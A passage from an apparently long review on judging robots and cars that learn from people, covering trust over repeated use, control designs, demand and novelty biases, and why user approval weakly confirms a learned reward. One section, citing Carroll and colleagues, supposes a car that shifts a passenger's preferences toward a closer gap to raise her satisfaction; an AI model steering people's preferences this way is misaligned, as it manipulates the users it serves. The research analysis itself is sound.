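Trust in automated cars tends to rise early and then level off. *The first impression counts* (2018) reports a simulator study with 20 drivers aged 25 to 45 and 20 aged 65 to 85. Both groups rated their trust and acceptance before their first automated drive, after it, and after a second one. Ratings started slightly positive, rose after the first drive and then remained stable. When the younger drivers later rode in a real automated car on a test track, their ratings did not fall. The ratings before the first drive were of a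 car that people had only imagined, so the rise shows that the experience was better than they expected, not that they came to like a driving style they had disliked.

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control used it on the same route ten times within two months. Trust and acceptance followed the power law of learning, with large gains at first that shrank with practice. They leveled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours of use, and did not decline afterward. Most of the experiments described so far collected ratings in one or two sessions, when ratings may still have been rising quickly.

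Discomfort with particular maneuvers may be more stable. In *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* (Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues, 2026), 28 people rode through the same simulated city drive twice, a year apart. The preset drive included 11 potentially uncomfortable events, such as roadworks and red lights, and people pressed a lever to show their discomfort from 0 to 100. The group's average discomfort at each point in the drive looked very similar in the two years, and the rank correlation between each person's average in the first year and in the second was .706.

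The correlation shows that the people who were most uncomfortable the first time tended to be so again, but it would be just as high if everybody had become calmer by the same amount. For example, participants also rode in a car that approached a truck from behind, and in the second year the researchers made the car brake much later. Discomfort rose substantially, but the correlation between the two years was .823. The similar average discomfort on the two city drives is therefore better evidence of stability. But one visit is too little experience for people to get used to a car, and Beggiato and colleagues accept that repeated rides could make people more comfortable.

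### A control group with an unchanging robot

To find out how much of a rise in ratings comes from the robot's learning, researchers need a comparison group whose robot stays the same. They could randomly assign people to two groups that start with identical robots, then let the robot learn between sessions in only one group.

| Average rating out of 7 | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
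| Robot that learns | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Unchanging robot | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.7 |

The rating of the learning robot rises by 1.0, but 0.7 of that also occurs with a robot that has learned nothing. The estimated effect of learning is the difference between the two rises:

(5.0 − 4.0) − (4.7 − 4.0) = 0.3

If the unchanging robot's rating had stayed at 4.0, learning would explain the whole rise. If it had fallen to 3.8 as early enthusiasm wore off, the effect of learning would be 1.2, which is more than the rise.

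If the change in people's ratings has a standard deviation of one point, the researchers would need about 175 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3. Most of the experiments described so far had far fewer people in total.

The comparison group also needs a task. If its members never teach their robot, the groups differ in effort as well as in whether their robots learn. But if they keep correcting a robot that never improves, frustration may lower their ratings and make learning look more valuable than it is. A yoked control would reduce this problem, because each comparison robot would change as often as its counterpart in the other group but would learn from somebody else's teaching.

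Even a good control can give a wrong estimate of the effect of learning, since people may find it harder to get used to a robot that keeps changing. If familiarity raised the learning group's ratings by only 0.4, the robot's learning would account for 0.6 of the rise instead of 0.3. To check this, the researchers could show this group the original version again in the last session, without identifying it. A rating of 4.4 would support the smaller estimate of familiarity's effect, although people might rate the old version lower because they had become used to the new one.

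Schwager and colleagues could have roughly estimated the effect of practice by asking their drivers to rate the ordinary speed-control function after every trip, not only the third.

### Why new demonstrations may not show the old preference

Using a robot can also change how people demonstrate a task, so asking them for new demonstrations may not avoid the problem with ratings. Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2021), in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, recorded how closely people followed another car in a moving simulator, then had each person experience automated driving with a 1.5 s gap and with a 0.5 s gap, in counterbalanced order. The researchers chose the gaps, so the car had not learned from anyone.

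When people took over again after the automated drive, they followed more closely than they had at the start. The change was larger after a drive with a 0.5 s gap than after one with a 1.5 s gap. It did not appear to depend on whether people had watched the road or played a game on a touch screen during the automated drive. The analysis included 28 of the 32 participants.

Participants always drove by hand before using the automation, and no group drove by hand throughout, so practice or boredom could explain some of the general shift toward shorter gaps. Practice or boredom is a poor explanation for the difference between the 0.5 s and 1.5 s conditions, because the order of those two conditions varied. Louw and colleagues cite studies of adaptive cruise control with differing results: shorter gaps after use, longer gaps among experienced users, and no change.

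Drivers in the experiment seemed unaware that they were following more closely, and they said they preferred longer gaps when the car was driving. A learner that treated their new demonstrations as an update of what they wanted would have shortened the gap when they said they wanted a longer one.

Repeated retraining could make the error grow. Suppose a driver keeps a gap of 1.0 s, and a car that learns from her keeps 0.9 s because of a small mistake in the inference. After a month she has moved halfway toward the car's gap, to 0.95 s. When the engineers retrain the car on her new driving, the same mistake makes it keep 0.85 s. Her gap shrinks by 0.05 s each round, so after ten rounds it is 0.5 s. The car never differed from her latest demonstration by more than 0.1 s, so a routine check of its accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

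Engineers can guard against this by keeping the original demonstrations and comparing every retrained car with them. If the new demonstrations differ from the originals, the engineers could ask the driver to demonstrate again after some weeks without the car. A return to 1.0 s would suggest that she had adjusted her driving to the car without changing what she wanted. If she stayed at 0.95 s, they would still need to find out whether she had formed a preference or only a habit.

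### Have people learned what suits them or settled for what they got?

Suppose her preference really has changed, and she now approves of a gap she once found too short. She may have learned what suits her. She used to fear that the car would brake too late, and she may have learned from many uneventful rides that it doesn't. Or she may have settled for what she was given, in which case she would have come to approve of almost any gap.

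Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, offer a way to state the problem precisely. In an ordinary model of decision-making, the reward function is fixed. In theirs, it depends on the person's current state of mind, θ, which can change along with the rest of the world:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

If the machine takes action a in situation s while the person's state of mind is θ, there is some probability that the situation becomes s′ and the state of mind becomes θ′. Because the machine's actions affect θ, they affect how the person will judge later actions. Someone must then decide which θ to use when judging the machine's behavior.

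The invented passenger from earlier, whose penalties were 3.25 for the 1.0 s gap and 3.0 for the 1.5 s gap, shows how much depends on that decision. Suppose she gets used to the 1.0 s gap after two rides, and her weight on danger falls from 2.25 to 1, which lowers the penalty for each later ride to 2.0. At 1.5 s, her weight never changes. The table gives the total penalty for each gap over ten rides, and lower is better.

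| Which preference judges the rides | 1.0 s car | 1.5 s car |
|---|---|---|
| Her original one | 32.5 | 30.0 |
| The one she has during each ride | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| The one she has at the end | 20.0 | 30.0 |

A car that maximizes her satisfaction during each ride, or at the end, will choose the 1.0 s gap. Giving her the gap she originally wanted would reduce the penalty by only 0.25 per ride, while getting her to mind closeness less reduces it by 1.25. The totals also treat penalties from different states of mind as if they were in the same units, which is hard to justify.

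Always using her original preference also has a drawback, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If she had good reasons to stop worrying, the car would still be driving to suit a fear she no longer has. They compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious. One of the too-cautious objectives allows a policy only if it ranks at least as high as doing nothing under every preference the person could come to have. If doing nothing means leaving the car at 1.5 s, this rule forbids any shorter gap, because 1.5 s ranks highest under her original preference.

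Under their definition, a machine influences people if their preferences develop differently than they would have without it, so even a robot that never learns can influence its users. A group with an unchanging robot is the right comparison for measuring the effect of the robot's learning, but a study of influence would also need a group with no robot. Their examples are small invented cases in which the preferences are known, and they acknowledge that real systems would have to learn how people's preferences change.

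*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes becoming better informed from changing one's values. If the passenger has learned that the car brakes reliably, a designer can treat her new, better-informed preference as what she would have wanted all along had she known. If her values have changed instead, the new preference is no more rational than the old one, and better information cannot settle which should count.

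*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes up the same model and argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so designers should decide which kinds of change are acceptable instead of trying to prevent all change. Carroll and colleagues partly agree, since they point out that people use tutoring and therapy programs in order to be changed. Neither position provides a way to test whether a particular passenger has learned something from the robot or just settled for how it behaves.

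An experiment could help show whether passengers learn which gap suits them or just get used to what they have. Researchers would randomly assign half the passengers to a month at 1.0 s followed by a month at 1.5 s, and give the other half the reverse order. Everyone would then choose which car to keep. If people had learned what suited them, about the same share of each group should choose 1.0 s. If they had just gotten used to what they had, each group should favor the gap it had experienced last. Their approval would then be a poor reason for choosing either gap, and the 1.5 s gap would at least leave more time to brake.

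## How much of a good rating comes from novelty or the wish to please?

Someone who has spent 20 minutes teaching a robot can usually guess what the researchers hope she will say about it, because they built it to learn from her and she has watched it change. One of them may also be standing beside her with the questionnaire. She may rate the robot highly because she likes how it behaves, but also because she wants the study to succeed or enjoys using a robot for the first time.

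### Wanting the study to succeed

Demand characteristics are cues that reveal a study's hypothesis to its participants. Orne's examples in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962) include campus rumors, what researchers say when they recruit people, the laboratory and the procedure itself. Orne argued that volunteers tend to share the experimenter's hopes for science and want to be a "good subject", which to them means behaving in a way that supports the hypothesis. He thought they did this largely without being aware of it.

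Orne argues that people become compliant when they take part in an experiment. When he asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favor, they asked "Why?", while people who had agreed to be in an experiment asked "Where?" In another trial, people received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. People kept going for hours even when written instructions told them to tear up every sheet they finished. Afterward, they said they had taken the task for an endurance test or something similar. Orne calls this work highly informal, with three or four people in each group, and it concerns obedience rather than ratings. An earlier study of his is more relevant, because it found an effect only in participants who could state the hypothesis.

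When a robot learns from its user, the user can easily guess the study's hypothesis. Orne notes that if researchers give a test twice with a treatment in between, even the dullest student knows the researchers expect a change. A study in which people rate a robot, teach it and rate it again has this form. Teaching also gives people a personal stake in the rating, because a low one may feel like admitting that they taught badly.

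The bias doesn't always raise ratings. Orne suspected that cues are most powerful when they convey a study's purpose without being obvious. People who fully realize what the experimenter wants may try so hard to be honest that they end up biased the other way. So researchers can't correct for the wish to please by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

Asking participants afterward whether they guessed the hypothesis is of limited help, because they know that guessing it could make their data useless, and the researchers don't want to lose the data either. Orne calls this a "pact of ignorance".

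### How large can the bias be?

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *Yours is Better!*, measured the bias by asking people to compare two things with no real difference between them. In Bangalore, India, an interviewer showed each of 200 men the same music video on two identical phones. She said that one phone used her new video player, then asked which looked better or whether they looked the same. Half the men were students at an elite scientific institute and half were auto rickshaw drivers. One interviewer was local, and the other was a foreigner who needed a translator to speak to the drivers.

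| Participants and interviewer | Preferred her phone | Preferred the other | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, foreign interviewer | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Drivers, local interviewer | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Students, foreign interviewer | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Students, local interviewer | 24 | 14 | 12 |

Overall, 103 men preferred the interviewer's phone and 41 preferred the other. In a second experiment with 250 more men, one clip had a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither phone, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the poor clip. When the foreign interviewer said the poor clip was playing on her own player, 27 of 50 preferred it. The effect was smaller among students, where the number who preferred the poor clip rose from 1 in 50 to 10 in 50.

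Participants gave detailed reasons. One student praised the interviewer's player for its better frame rate and reduced blur, despite having seen the same clip twice. Dell and colleagues conclude that people seemed to believe what they said. That is hard to tell from comments alone, since some participants in the choice-blindness experiments admitted making up reasons to play along. Either way, a thoughtful explanation doesn't prove that a product is better.

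The foreign interviewer's role is less certain. Her extra influence over the drivers was not statistically significant with identical clips (p = .13) and only just significant with the poor clip (p = .049). She also brought a translator, so the drivers faced two people instead of one.

Economists have found much smaller effects. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) changed what participants believed the researchers wanted and tested how much this could shift the results. Across 11 classic tasks, their bounds on the effect averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and they think typical demand effects are probably modest. In a 2017 working paper, de Quidt and colleagues describe seven preregistered experiments with about 19,000 people. Participants' sensitivity to what they thought the researchers wanted varied with the task and with where they were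 recruited.

The phone experiment can be put on roughly the same scale by scoring each answer 1 if it favors the interviewer's phone, −1 if it favors the other and 0 if it reports no difference. The average over all 200 men is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.79, so the bias is about 0.4 standard deviations. It ranges from 0.24 standard deviations for students with the local interviewer to 0.77 for drivers with the foreign one.

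Robot studies are probably closer to the phone experiment than to the economists' experiments. According to the World Bank blog post *more experimenter demand effects*, the economists ran theirs online, mostly on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Their participants never met a researcher, whereas people in a robot laboratory often give their answers to someone who built the robot. But people rating robots usually have real differences to judge by. Even when the foreign interviewer claimed the poor clip, 38 of 50 students chose the sharp one.

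On a seven-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, 0.13 standard deviations is 0.16 points and 0.4 is about half a point. The wish to please could therefore explain a half-point advantage for a robot that people know has learned from them. It is less likely to explain a nearly unanimous result, since even with the foreign interviewer, one in six drivers who had a preference chose the other phone. Hardly any of de Heuvel and colleagues' 24 participants rated a standard planner above the controller that had learned from them, so they probably had some reason besides politeness, such as the distance the robot kept.

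Disabled and older people may feel more pressure to please than the students who often take part in these studies. A person who hopes that a robot will help her eat or dress may not want to discourage the people developing it. Dell and colleagues cite a study in Indonesia in which government workers in health centers had trouble collecting useful ratings because patients were reluctant to criticize. Researchers who ask people with paralysis to approve a robot's rules could meet the same reluctance, especially if the request comes through a caregiver.

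### The appeal of something new

People may also favor a machine because it is new, regardless of who made it. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) had 48 people compare pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two products in each pair worked identically, differing only in details such as color or font and in whether they were labeled "old" or "new". The researchers balanced the labels and the order across participants.

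In the pair where the label had the strongest effect, 77% of people preferred the product labeled "new". The label had much less effect on ratings. It raised ratings of the search engine by at most 7.1%, while ratings of the chatbots depended on which one a person preferred. People also performed slightly better with the "new" mouse, missing 9.7% fewer targets. People enthusiastic about technology were still swayed by the label, so recruiting engineers would not remove the bias.

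The contrast between 77% and 7.1% matters for robot studies that report only which robot people chose. When two robots are nearly the same, a slight preference can decide the choice for most people. A large majority then shows that most people preferred the same robot, but not that they saw much difference between the two.

Novelty can distort a comparison between a learning machine and a familiar one, but it gives no advantage to either of two equally unfamiliar robots. The drivers in Schwager and colleagues' simulator study regularly used driver assistance, so the ordinary speed control probably resembled something they knew, while a version that learned from them did not.

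A label cannot show how ratings change as the newness wears off. Ma and colleagues report that in earlier research on activity trackers, virtual reality, large displays and educational games, engagement often rose sharply at first and then declined. Ratings of automated driving can instead rise with experience, as when new users' trust in adaptive cruise control rose over their first five drives.

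Both patterns are possible because an unfamiliar robot can be exciting and alarming at once. Suppose excitement adds 0.5 points to someone's first rating and unease subtracts 0.8. If both feelings are gone a month later, her rating rises by 0.3, even though excitement had inflated the first one. A rising rating therefore doesn't rule out a novelty effect.

Long-term studies are also hard to compare. Ma and colleagues cite work by Leichtmann and Rohlfing, who found that attempts to replicate human-robot interaction research often fail because researchers measure concepts such as trust inconsistently. If trust rises in one study and falls in another, the two questionnaires may have measured different things.

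### What did the main studies guard against?

The table compares how five of the experiments described earlier handled these problems. "Stranger's version" means participants also judged behavior that came from another person.

| Experiment | Participants | What they knew about the source | Order | Stranger's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | 15 students | Not that any ride was their own | Random | Yes |
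| de Heuvel and colleagues | 24 people without robotics expertise | Not which controller was theirs, though its style could reveal it | Fixed, own last | No |
| Losey and colleagues, learning arm or ordinary arm | 10 people with technical backgrounds | They felt how each arm responded to their pushes | Balanced | No |
| Losey and colleagues, one weight or all weights | 12 people, 11 with technical backgrounds | Which method was running and how it worked | Balanced | No |
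| Schwager and colleagues | 43 internal recruits | That the functions adapted to them in some way | Fixed, adaptive second | No |

Basu and colleagues took the most care to hide their purpose. Besides disguising the replays, they avoided the phrase "driving style" and screened people with indirect questions, such as whether they were conservative or adventurous drivers. Participants who wanted to confirm the hypothesis that people prefer a style other than their own could not have known which ride to rate lower.

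Participants could still have tried to look responsible. They thought aloud during the rides and gave their ratings in an interview, so they may have been reluctant to praise the aggressive car in front of a researcher. They could also have claimed the gentler driving as their own. The wish to look responsible might therefore explain some of the preference for defensive driving and some of the strong correlation between the style people preferred and the one they thought was theirs. Answering privately on a screen would have reduced the pressure.

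Losey and colleagues explained their two methods to participants to keep them from learning how the robot worked partway through a task, which would have made the early and late trials hard to compare.

Schwager and colleagues told drivers less, but many worked out during the drives how the adaptive function learned. Drivers' general satisfaction was higher with the adaptive function by about 0.7 standard deviations of their individual changes, which is no larger than the strongest bias in the phone experiment. But these drivers did not seem eager to please, since some rated the adaptive function below the ordinary one. The fall in interventions is also reassuring, though the wish to please can affect behavior too. Dell and colleagues cite a field trial in which people changed how they used a system partly to give the researchers good data.

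### Trying a stranger's robot

A yoked control separates personal fit from the general quality of behavior learned from people. Suppose people give an average rating of 5.5 out of 7 to the robot that learned from them, 5.1 to one that learned from a stranger, and 4.0 to a generic robot that learned from nobody. The gain over the generic robot then has two parts:

5.5 − 4.0 = (5.5 − 5.1) + (5.1 − 4.0) = 0.4 + 1.1

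Only 0.4 points of the 1.5-point gain come from personal fit. The other 1.1 points come from behavior that a robot taught by a stranger also shows, such as keeping a comfortable distance from people. Without that robot as a comparison, researchers could credit personalization with the whole gain, nearly four times its real effect.

The 0.4 also depends on how much people differ. If everybody wanted the same thing, participants would rate a stranger's robot as highly as their own, even if both robots had learned perfectly. Researchers should draw several strangers at random for each participant, because picking the one whose demonstrations look most different would exaggerate the benefit of personalization.

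A yoked control also needs more participants, because the difference it measures is small. If the difference between each person's ratings of the two robots has a standard deviation of one point, a study needs about 50 people for an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 0.4 points. That is twice as many as de Heuvel and colleagues had.

The comparison is valid only if people can't tell which robot learned from them. If recognizing their own teaching raises their rating by 0.3, only 0.1 of the 0.4 difference reflects better behavior. Researchers can measure the effect of this belief with sham personalization, telling people that a robot learned from them when it did not. In the invented example below, the researchers vary what they tell people independently of whether the robot actually learned from them.

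| Average rating out of 7 | Told "it learned from you" | Told "it learned from someone else" |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the participant | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Learned from a stranger | 5.5 | 5.1 |

Better fit adds 0.3 to the rating in both columns, and the description adds 0.4 in both rows. In a study where everyone was told the truth, the comparison would be between 5.8 and 5.1, and more than half of the 0.7 advantage would come from what people had heard.

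The experiment in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* also led people to believe that a robot was learning from them when it was not. But it included no robot that did learn, so it could not show how much the belief alone raises a robot's ratings.

Sham personalization requires deception, which researchers have to explain to participants afterward. The deception can also spoil later studies. Orne observed that students had become so used to it that they often distrusted psychologists who were being honest. The method is hard to use with physical corrections, because people who push a robot's arm and feel it return to its old path will know that it hasn't learned. It could also be dangerous when a robot touches people, because a stranger's force limits might hurt them. Researchers would have to restrict the robot to forces that are safe for both the participant and the stranger.

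### Other remedies and what they cost

Blind raters who did not teach the robots have no teaching of their own to defend. But they can judge only a robot's general quality or its resemblance to the demonstrations, not whether it suits the teacher. It is often better for the teacher to rate the robots and for a researcher who doesn't know which robot is which to collect the ratings. This requires an extra staff member who has not watched the teaching.

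Making participants choose between two robots removes the effect of general generosity, because someone who wants to be kind to both still has to pick one. It does not remove favoritism, since Dell and colleagues' participants also chose between two options, and many picked the one that belonged to the person asking. A forced choice therefore helps only if participants think both robots matter equally to the researchers.

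Repeated sessions allow the novelty to fade, but they take weeks, and some participants will drop out. Suppose 30 people rate a robot 4.5 on average in the first session, and the ten who like it least, who average 3.0, never return. The average will rise to 5.25 even if none of the remaining 20 changes their rating. Researchers should compare later ratings with the same people's first ratings, and report the ratings given by those who dropped out.

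De Quidt and colleagues' approach can show whether a result would hold even if participants strongly wished to please. Researchers could tell some participants that they hope for high ratings and others that they hope for low ones. Suppose the personalized robot averages 5.7 when researchers ask for high ratings and 5.2 when they ask for low ones, while the generic robot averages 4.3 and 3.7. The comparison least favorable to personalization, 5.2 against 4.3, still shows a gain of 0.9, and the most favorable, 5.7 against 3.7, shows a gain of 2.0.

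These limits hold only if the deliberate requests influence people in the intended direction and at least as strongly as the hints in an ordinary session. If Orne is right that obvious pressure can make people overcorrect, a blunt request for high ratings might lower ratings instead. The method also needs several groups of participants, which is much easier to arrange online than with a robot that takes an hour to teach.

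Simply Psychology's *Demand Characteristics In Psychology* describes an easier check from Orne's research on hypnosis. He compared people under hypnosis with simulators, who faced the same cues but only pretended to be hypnotized. If both groups behaved alike, the cues alone could explain the behavior. Robotics researchers could describe the teaching session to people who never see the trained robots, then ask them to fill in the questionnaire as if they had. If these people also rate the personalized robot 1.5 points above the generic one, the real participants' ratings are weak evidence that they liked its behavior. This wouldn't prove that the real participants were being polite, since they may have ignored the cues. But if the gap is only 0.2 among people who never saw the robots, the wish to please probably explains little of the real participants' 1.5-point gap.

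## Does endorsement show that the inferred reward is right?

Even when researchers have ruled out novelty and politeness as reasons for people's approval, the reward inferred from their demonstrations may still be wrong, because a robot that optimizes a wrong reward can behave in ways people like. How much this matters depends on whether the robot will keep working in the conditions where people approved of its behavior.

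### Why approval might be enough

A person is the only judge of their own preferences. If a passenger has ridden at a gap of 1.5 s for a month and likes it, an engineer who insists that the passenger's true reward calls for 1.2 s can support the claim only with other things the passenger has said or done. Nobody can check the passenger's comfort the way a doctor can measure blood pressure and tell a patient that a new drug he likes isn't working.

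She wants a comfortable ride, and the reward function is only a means of producing one. When she approves after riding in the car, she has also tested whether it gives her that ride, with the features, the assumed value of β, the planner and the brakes all working together. An error in the learned weights doesn't harm her if it never changes how the car drives.

The mathematics of reward functions supports this view. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, count a robot as exactly aligned with a person if it behaves optimally under the person's reward function, even if its own reward function is different. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which changes to a reward never alter the best behavior. Engineers can multiply the reward by a positive number, or add a term based on a potential, ψ, which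 assigns a number to each situation:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·ψ(s′) − ψ(s)

Here the robot takes action a in situation s and ends up in s′, and γ is a discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For example, if ψ is higher the closer the robot is to the sink, the robot gets extra reward for approaching the sink and loses that reward when it leaves. Over a long run, the added terms cancel except for −ψ at the starting point, which is the same whatever the robot does.

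Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity in a learned reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in use. For example, if a robot arm will only ever carry mugs across one unchanging table, and its owner approves of how it does so, she has no reason to care which of these rewards it learned.

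This is a good argument about the behavior she has seen. But Brown and colleagues' definition of alignment covers more than that. They call a robot approximately aligned if

V_best(s) − V_robot(s) ≤ ε for every state s

Each V is the expected total reward from state s onward under the person's own reward function, and ε is the loss she will tolerate. Her approval suggests that the loss was tolerable in the situations she saw, but the definition requires it to be tolerable in all situations.

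### A laptop on the left of the table

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell used the term degeneracy for the problem that the same observed behavior is optimal under many reward functions. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, under which every behavior is equally good. They can also include rewards that a person might really hold.

Imagine an arm that carries a mug from the near side of a table to the far side. The table is 100 cm wide, and x is the mug's distance in centimeters from the left edge as it crosses. A laptop sits at 20 cm. The direct route crosses at 50 cm, and straying from it costs (x − 50)²/40. Two rewards fit the owner's demonstrations:

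Avoid the laptop: |x − 20| − (x − 50)²/40

Avoid the left side: x − (x − 50)²/40

Both rewards are highest at x = 70, so under either one the mug crosses 50 cm to the right of the laptop, and the owner approves. The two scores differ by exactly 20 for every path to the right of the laptop, so both rewards rank those paths in the same order, and even asking her to rank them would not distinguish the rewards.

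Then someone moves the laptop to 70 cm. An arm that learned to avoid the laptop will now cross at 30 cm, but one that learned to avoid the left side will still cross at 70 cm and carry coffee over the laptop.

Learning programs do make this kind of mistake. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so an agent can confuse getting the coin with running to the right. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports experiments in which learned rewards made very few errors on test data but led to poor behavior when a program optimized them. Optimization led the program into situations the training data had not covered, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low. Irrelevant features and noise in the preferences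 made the problem worse.

A change in how the world responds to the robot can have the same effect. Suppose a robot sets a cup on a steady shelf, where it stays upright 90% of the time. The owner's reward is 1 for an upright cup and −5 for a fallen one, which averages 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A wrong reward of 0 for an upright cup and 4 for a fallen one also averages 0.4, so a planner would value the steady shelf equally under both. On a wobbly shelf where half the cups fall, the owner's reward averages −2 and the wrong one averages 2, so a robot with the wrong reward would prefer the wobbly shelf.

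Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the learner's data cannot distinguish rewards with the same average, the learned reward can be almost anything for actions that have different consequences in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on both the action and its outcome. It also describes the worst case, since a learner designed on the assumption that fallen cups are bad would never infer the absurd reward.

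Demonstrations alone can't distinguish between the two cup rewards, but a comparison can, because the owner will prefer a run that leaves the cup upright to one that leaves it fallen. Skalse and colleagues find that the best behavior alone leaves the reward more ambiguous than almost any other kind of data they analyze. Someone who ranks a robot's inferior options therefore usually gives more information about the reward than someone who only approves of its best one.

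### What people see and what they notice

People usually judge a robot after watching it in a few scenes, often the ones where they taught it. In one simulation in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the demonstrations did not account for the mug's height above the table, but the learned reward still produced good paths. Paths that did well on the other three features apparently tended to do well on height too. A person watching those paths would have had no reason to suspect the robot had learned nothing about height.

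People can also miss a fault in behavior they are watching. In the same paper's user study, people who watched what the robot had learned often misidentified the objective it had neglected, even though they knew all the objectives and the researchers had told them that the robot was bad at the task. Five of the 12 still preferred watching the robot to the other methods, and five preferred having it name the neglected feature. If people often can't identify the fault in a robot they know is faulty, some will probably approve of a faulty robot when nobody has warned them.

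The comparison can also be too easy to show that the inferred reward is right. Losey and colleagues' learning arm only had to beat an arm that never learned, and an arm with a partly wrong reward might have done that too.

Safety filters hide a robot's worst motions and can also distort the inferred reward. *Asking Smarter Questions* cites earlier work showing that reward models calibrated on filtered behavior give too much reward to behavior that people reject.

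Practitioners can struggle to judge a reward function by inspecting it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a study in which practitioners chose between reward functions. When they saw only the functions, they picked the one that led to better behavior 65% of the time, and 55% of participants did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how well each function's ranking of trajectories matched a person's, they chose correctly 93% of the time. Robot researchers could compare a learned reward's ranking of trajectories with the teacher's, including trajectories the robot would never choose.

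### How much should approval change belief?

Suppose researchers think a reward has a 50% chance of being right. People endorse the behavior from a right reward 90% of the time and the behavior from a wrong one 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one endorsement raises the probability that the reward is right to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

If a harder test cuts the approval rate for wrong rewards to 30%, an endorsement raises the probability that the inferred reward is right to 75%. If the approval rate for wrong rewards is 85% because the baseline is weak, the probability barely moves, to 51%.

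Further approval in the same scene may provide no more evidence that the reward is right. Suppose two-thirds of wrong rewards produce exactly the same behavior in that scene as the right one, and people always reject the behavior the rest produce. People then approve of behavior under a wrong reward 60% of the time (two-thirds of 90%), as before, and one endorsement again raises the probability that the reward is right to 60%. After ten endorsements it is still 60%, because the first rules out the wrong rewards that produce different behavior, and people approve of the others as often as the right one. The arm's owner could therefore approve of it repeatedly in the same scene without learning whether it avoids the laptop or the left side.

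The rate at which people endorse wrong rewards is the hardest of these numbers to know, and no study of robots taught by demonstration appears to have measured it. Brown and colleagues built a related "driver's test" for simulated cars. Each question presents two trajectories, and the car's answer is the one its reward ranks higher. When simulated people supplied the answer key, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one needed only six questions. When real people supplied it in a small pilot, accuracy was 72%. If the errors were evenly split between failing good cars and passing bad ones, a pass would raise the probability that a car is good from 50% to 72%.

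### Why is rejection ambiguous too?

With the original figures, people reject behavior optimized under a right reward 10% of the time and under a wrong one 40% of the time. One rejection therefore lowers the probability that the reward is right from 50% to 20%, a larger change than an endorsement produces. But this assumes that the robot plans and moves correctly. A person may reject the behavior because the planner missed the best path or a worn joint made the arm shake, even if the reward is right.

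Suppose there is a 30% chance that a fault of this kind spoils the behavior, and people always reject spoiled behavior. They will then reject a right reward 37% of the time and a wrong one 58% of the time. A rejection lowers the probability that the reward is right only to 39%, because the fault could have caused the rejection. An endorsement still raises the probability to 60%, because the fault reduces approval of right and wrong rewards in the same proportion.

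A different problem arises when the inferred reward is wrong because of the interface rather than the person's preferences or the robot's features. In *I Know What You Meant*, each of three tasks prevented people from demonstrating the motion they wanted. A standard Bayesian learner learned suboptimal behavior because it reproduced what they had managed to show. The paper's method, which assumes that people may have had fewer options than the robot's model includes, recovered their rewards more accurately.

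Researchers can test the learned reward separately from the planner and hardware by showing the person pairs of simulated trajectories and checking whether the reward ranks them as she does. If the rankings agree but she dislikes what the physical robot does, the problem is more likely to be in the planner or hardware. This works only if the pairs resemble the behavior she dislikes, because a reward can rank ordinary trajectories correctly and still misrank the extreme ones that a planner finds.

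### What each result supports

| Result | Behavior shown | Behavior in new scenes | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in the teaching scene | Acceptable | Little evidence | One of many that fit |
| Approval in a scene where rival rewards would behave differently | Acceptable | Some evidence for similar changes | More likely than those rivals |
| Rejection in the teaching scene | Not acceptable | Unknown until someone finds the cause | Possibly right, if the planner or hardware failed |
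| Approval in the teaching scene, then rejection in a new one | Acceptable only in the teaching scene | Unreliable | Probably wrong, if the planner and hardware still work |

A person may rate behavior "acceptable" without having seen a better option, so the rating does not show that the behavior is the best available. In the last row, the planner also needs checking, because a new layout can be harder to plan for. Palan and colleagues could attribute their IRL arm's failure in a rearranged scene to the reward because they examined the learned weights and knew the assigned goal.

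### Which scenes make the best tests?

Changing the scene does not necessarily make the test harder. If the owner moves the laptop from 20 cm to 45 cm, the mug still crosses at 70 cm under both rewards. The two rewards produce different paths only when the laptop is more than 50 cm from the left edge.

| Laptop position | Path if avoiding the laptop | Path if avoiding the left side | Reward lost | Information from one choice |
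|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 70 cm | 70 cm | 0 | 0 bits |
| 45 cm | 70 cm | 70 cm | 0 | 0 bits |
| 55 cm | 30 cm | 70 cm | 10 | 0.21 bits |
| 70 cm | 30 cm | 70 cm | 40 | 0.47 bits |

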